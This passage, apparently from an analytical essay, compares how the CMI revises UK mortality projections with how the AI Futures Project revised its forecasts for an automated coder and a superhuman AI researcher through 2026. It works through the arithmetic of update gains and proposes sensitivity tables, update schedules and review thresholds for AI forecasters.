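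A 2% improvement in 2026 would therefore exceed the 0.5% limit. Improvement was running at 2% after 16 weeks of the year, though the CMI called the full-year outcome highly uncertain.

For men, life expectancy would stay the same only if mortality rose by about 0.4%, as one would expect if the smoothing had treated part of 2025's unusually low mortality as temporary.

The table also shows that a single year of data strongly affects the forecast. Each extra percentage point of improvement in that year adds about 0.43% to men's life expectancy. By the same arithmetic as for the long-term rate, a permanent 1% cut in death rates at every age adds about a month, or 0.4%, to a life expectancy of 22 years. The forecast therefore moves about as much as it would if the whole surprise were a lasting shift in the level of death rates. The model probably treats part of the surprise as a lasting shift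 and also projects slightly faster improvement.

With this much sensitivity, reviews will be frequent. If yearly improvement has a standard deviation of 2 points, as assumed earlier for the slowdown after 2011, men's life expectancy would move by more than 0.5% in over half of years. LCP raised the same objection before the policy's first test. CMI_2025 then raised men's life expectancy at 65 by 0.68%. The CMI reviewed four parts of its method, including the shape of the overlay and its estimate of the latest year's population, and kept them all.

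Pension schemes have good reason to want steady forecasts. The UK government values public service pension promises at about £1.3 trillion, so a revision that changed this value by 0.5% would add or remove £6.5 billion. Users can also delay adopting a new version. In a survey by the CMI (2026), about a quarter of the insurers and reinsurers that named a likely version for the end of 2026 expected to still be using CMI_2024.

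### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revises its forecasts much more often and by much larger amounts. One milestone it forecasts is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put this milestone about three to five years later than its previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before the milestone is reached, according to the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

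About three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates the other way. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group listed four main reasons.

| Change | Type of change |
|---|---|
| Added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New data |
| Switched to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* | Revised measurements, on a larger set of tasks |
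| Cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Judgement, informed by the new results and a fresh look at old ones |
| Cut the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one (Kokotajlo only) | Judgement, after seeing how impressive Opus 4.6 was |

The group also mentioned the fast growth of Claude Code's revenue, the pace of events compared with *AI 2027*, and AI company researchers who still expected automated research soon. It gave the researchers' opinions little weight.

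Opus 4.6 raised the forecast's estimated pace of progress and, for Kokotajlo, also lowered the level that AI would need to reach. These changes could reflect separate lessons, since a model may be more useful than its time horizon suggests. But if easy tasks or a lucky result made Opus 4.6 look better than it was, the same error could have entered the forecast twice.

By a rough calculation, the shorter doubling time accounts for about three-quarters of the change in Kokotajlo's date, and the lower target accounts for the rest. At 80% success, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of a little over an hour, about 12.4 doublings short of three working years. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings that target forward by about 19 months. Lowering the target to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The actual revision was smaller than the combined 25 months, partly because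 the group's model allows growth to accelerate.

A similar calculation gives an estimate of the two forecasters' gains on the pace. Both started from a doubling time of 5.5 months, or 2.2 doublings a year. METR's fastest estimate in January, for models released since 2024, was 4.1 a year. Kokotajlo moved to 3.0, 43% of the way to that estimate, and Lifland moved to 2.7, 25% of the way. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, or 3.3 a year, suggests that both could have moved further.

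In August, the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and two new methods. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, and the other extrapolates AI company revenue. Both gave dates similar to those from the time-horizon method, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same forecasters had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They also specified that their dates assume no deliberate slowdown, which some of them had already been assuming and others had not considered carefully.

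### An estimate the model had nearly ruled out

The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI assistance was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.

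One of their methods kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and the median date in those futures was February 2027. This filtering treats 1.7 as exact, although a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR.

The gain formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose the original forecast centred on a speed-up of 1.2, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7. Its standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is then about 0.20. If METR's range is a 90% interval, its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the same scale. The gain is 0.20²/(0.20² + 0.25²), or 39%, and the revised speed-up is about 1.4. That is still a large revision, but the filtered simulations would need to include many futures with a speed-up below 1.7.

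However, this calculation relies on the original model, and an outcome with a probability below 4% is a reason to trust that model less. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in it but reached no firm conclusion. They also used simpler extrapolations that relied less on the model, and most of these put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations also support an earlier date, but the specific estimate of February 2027 depends largely on the filtering.

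Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the November revisions but thought that many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. Mowshowitz also worried that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. Both criticisms could be right, because a forecaster who adjusts too little after each small surprise builds up an error and may then correct it all at once after one striking report.

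### Which rules AI forecasters could adopt

The CMI's sensitivity table looks like the easiest and most useful rule to transfer. A forecaster who publishes one in advance can't choose the gain after seeing whether the result is welcome. Suppose the best time horizon is 40 hours now and doubles every 3.6 months, so the forecast for three months from now is 71 hours. The forecaster could publish the following table today.

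| Horizon measured in three months | Revised estimate, keeping 27% of the surprise | Revised estimate, keeping 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 61 hours | 50 hours |
| 71 hours | 71 hours | 71 hours |
| 143 hours | 86 hours | 109 hours |

If the slope stays the same, forecasts for later dates change by the same proportion as the estimate. A full table would also show how much the slope would change and how wide the new interval would be. An AI Futures Project author expects new data to narrow the range of dates on average, but thinks slow progress could widen it by pushing more possible dates into the distant future.

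AI forecasters could also follow CMI_2025, which kept its method fixed while the data changed. With some extra work, they could run the old model on the new data, publish the result, and then show the effect of each change in method or judgement. If the AI Futures Project had done this in April, readers could have seen how much of the 18-month shift came from new results alone.

If time horizons had been doubling every seven months and switched to doubling every 3.6 months just after an annual release, the published forecast would be too low by a factor of three by the next release. With quarterly releases, it would be too low by a factor of only 1.3. More frequent updates also call for a smaller gain each time, because less true change occurs between measurements while the noise stays the same. A yearly q of 1 becomes 0.25 per quarter, and the gain falls from 62% to 39%.

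The AI Futures Project already aims for quarterly updates, but other work delayed its second-quarter update until August, and its November update came outside the normal schedule. A regular schedule with exceptions for major news would probably suit AI forecasting better than strict dates or revisions after every new model.

A review threshold is the hardest rule to adapt. Kokotajlo's April revision shortened the expected wait for an automated coder by well over a third, so a limit of 0.5% would trigger a review at every update. A limit on the size of the surprise would work better, but it would have to be wide because time horizon measurements are so noisy. If the noise were as large as in the February measurement of Opus 4.6 (roughly 0.9 doublings), measurement error alone would exceed a limit of one doubling about 27% of the time. A limit of two doublings would reduce false alarms to about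 3%, but if progress stopped completely, the gap between forecast and measurement would take about seven months to reach it.
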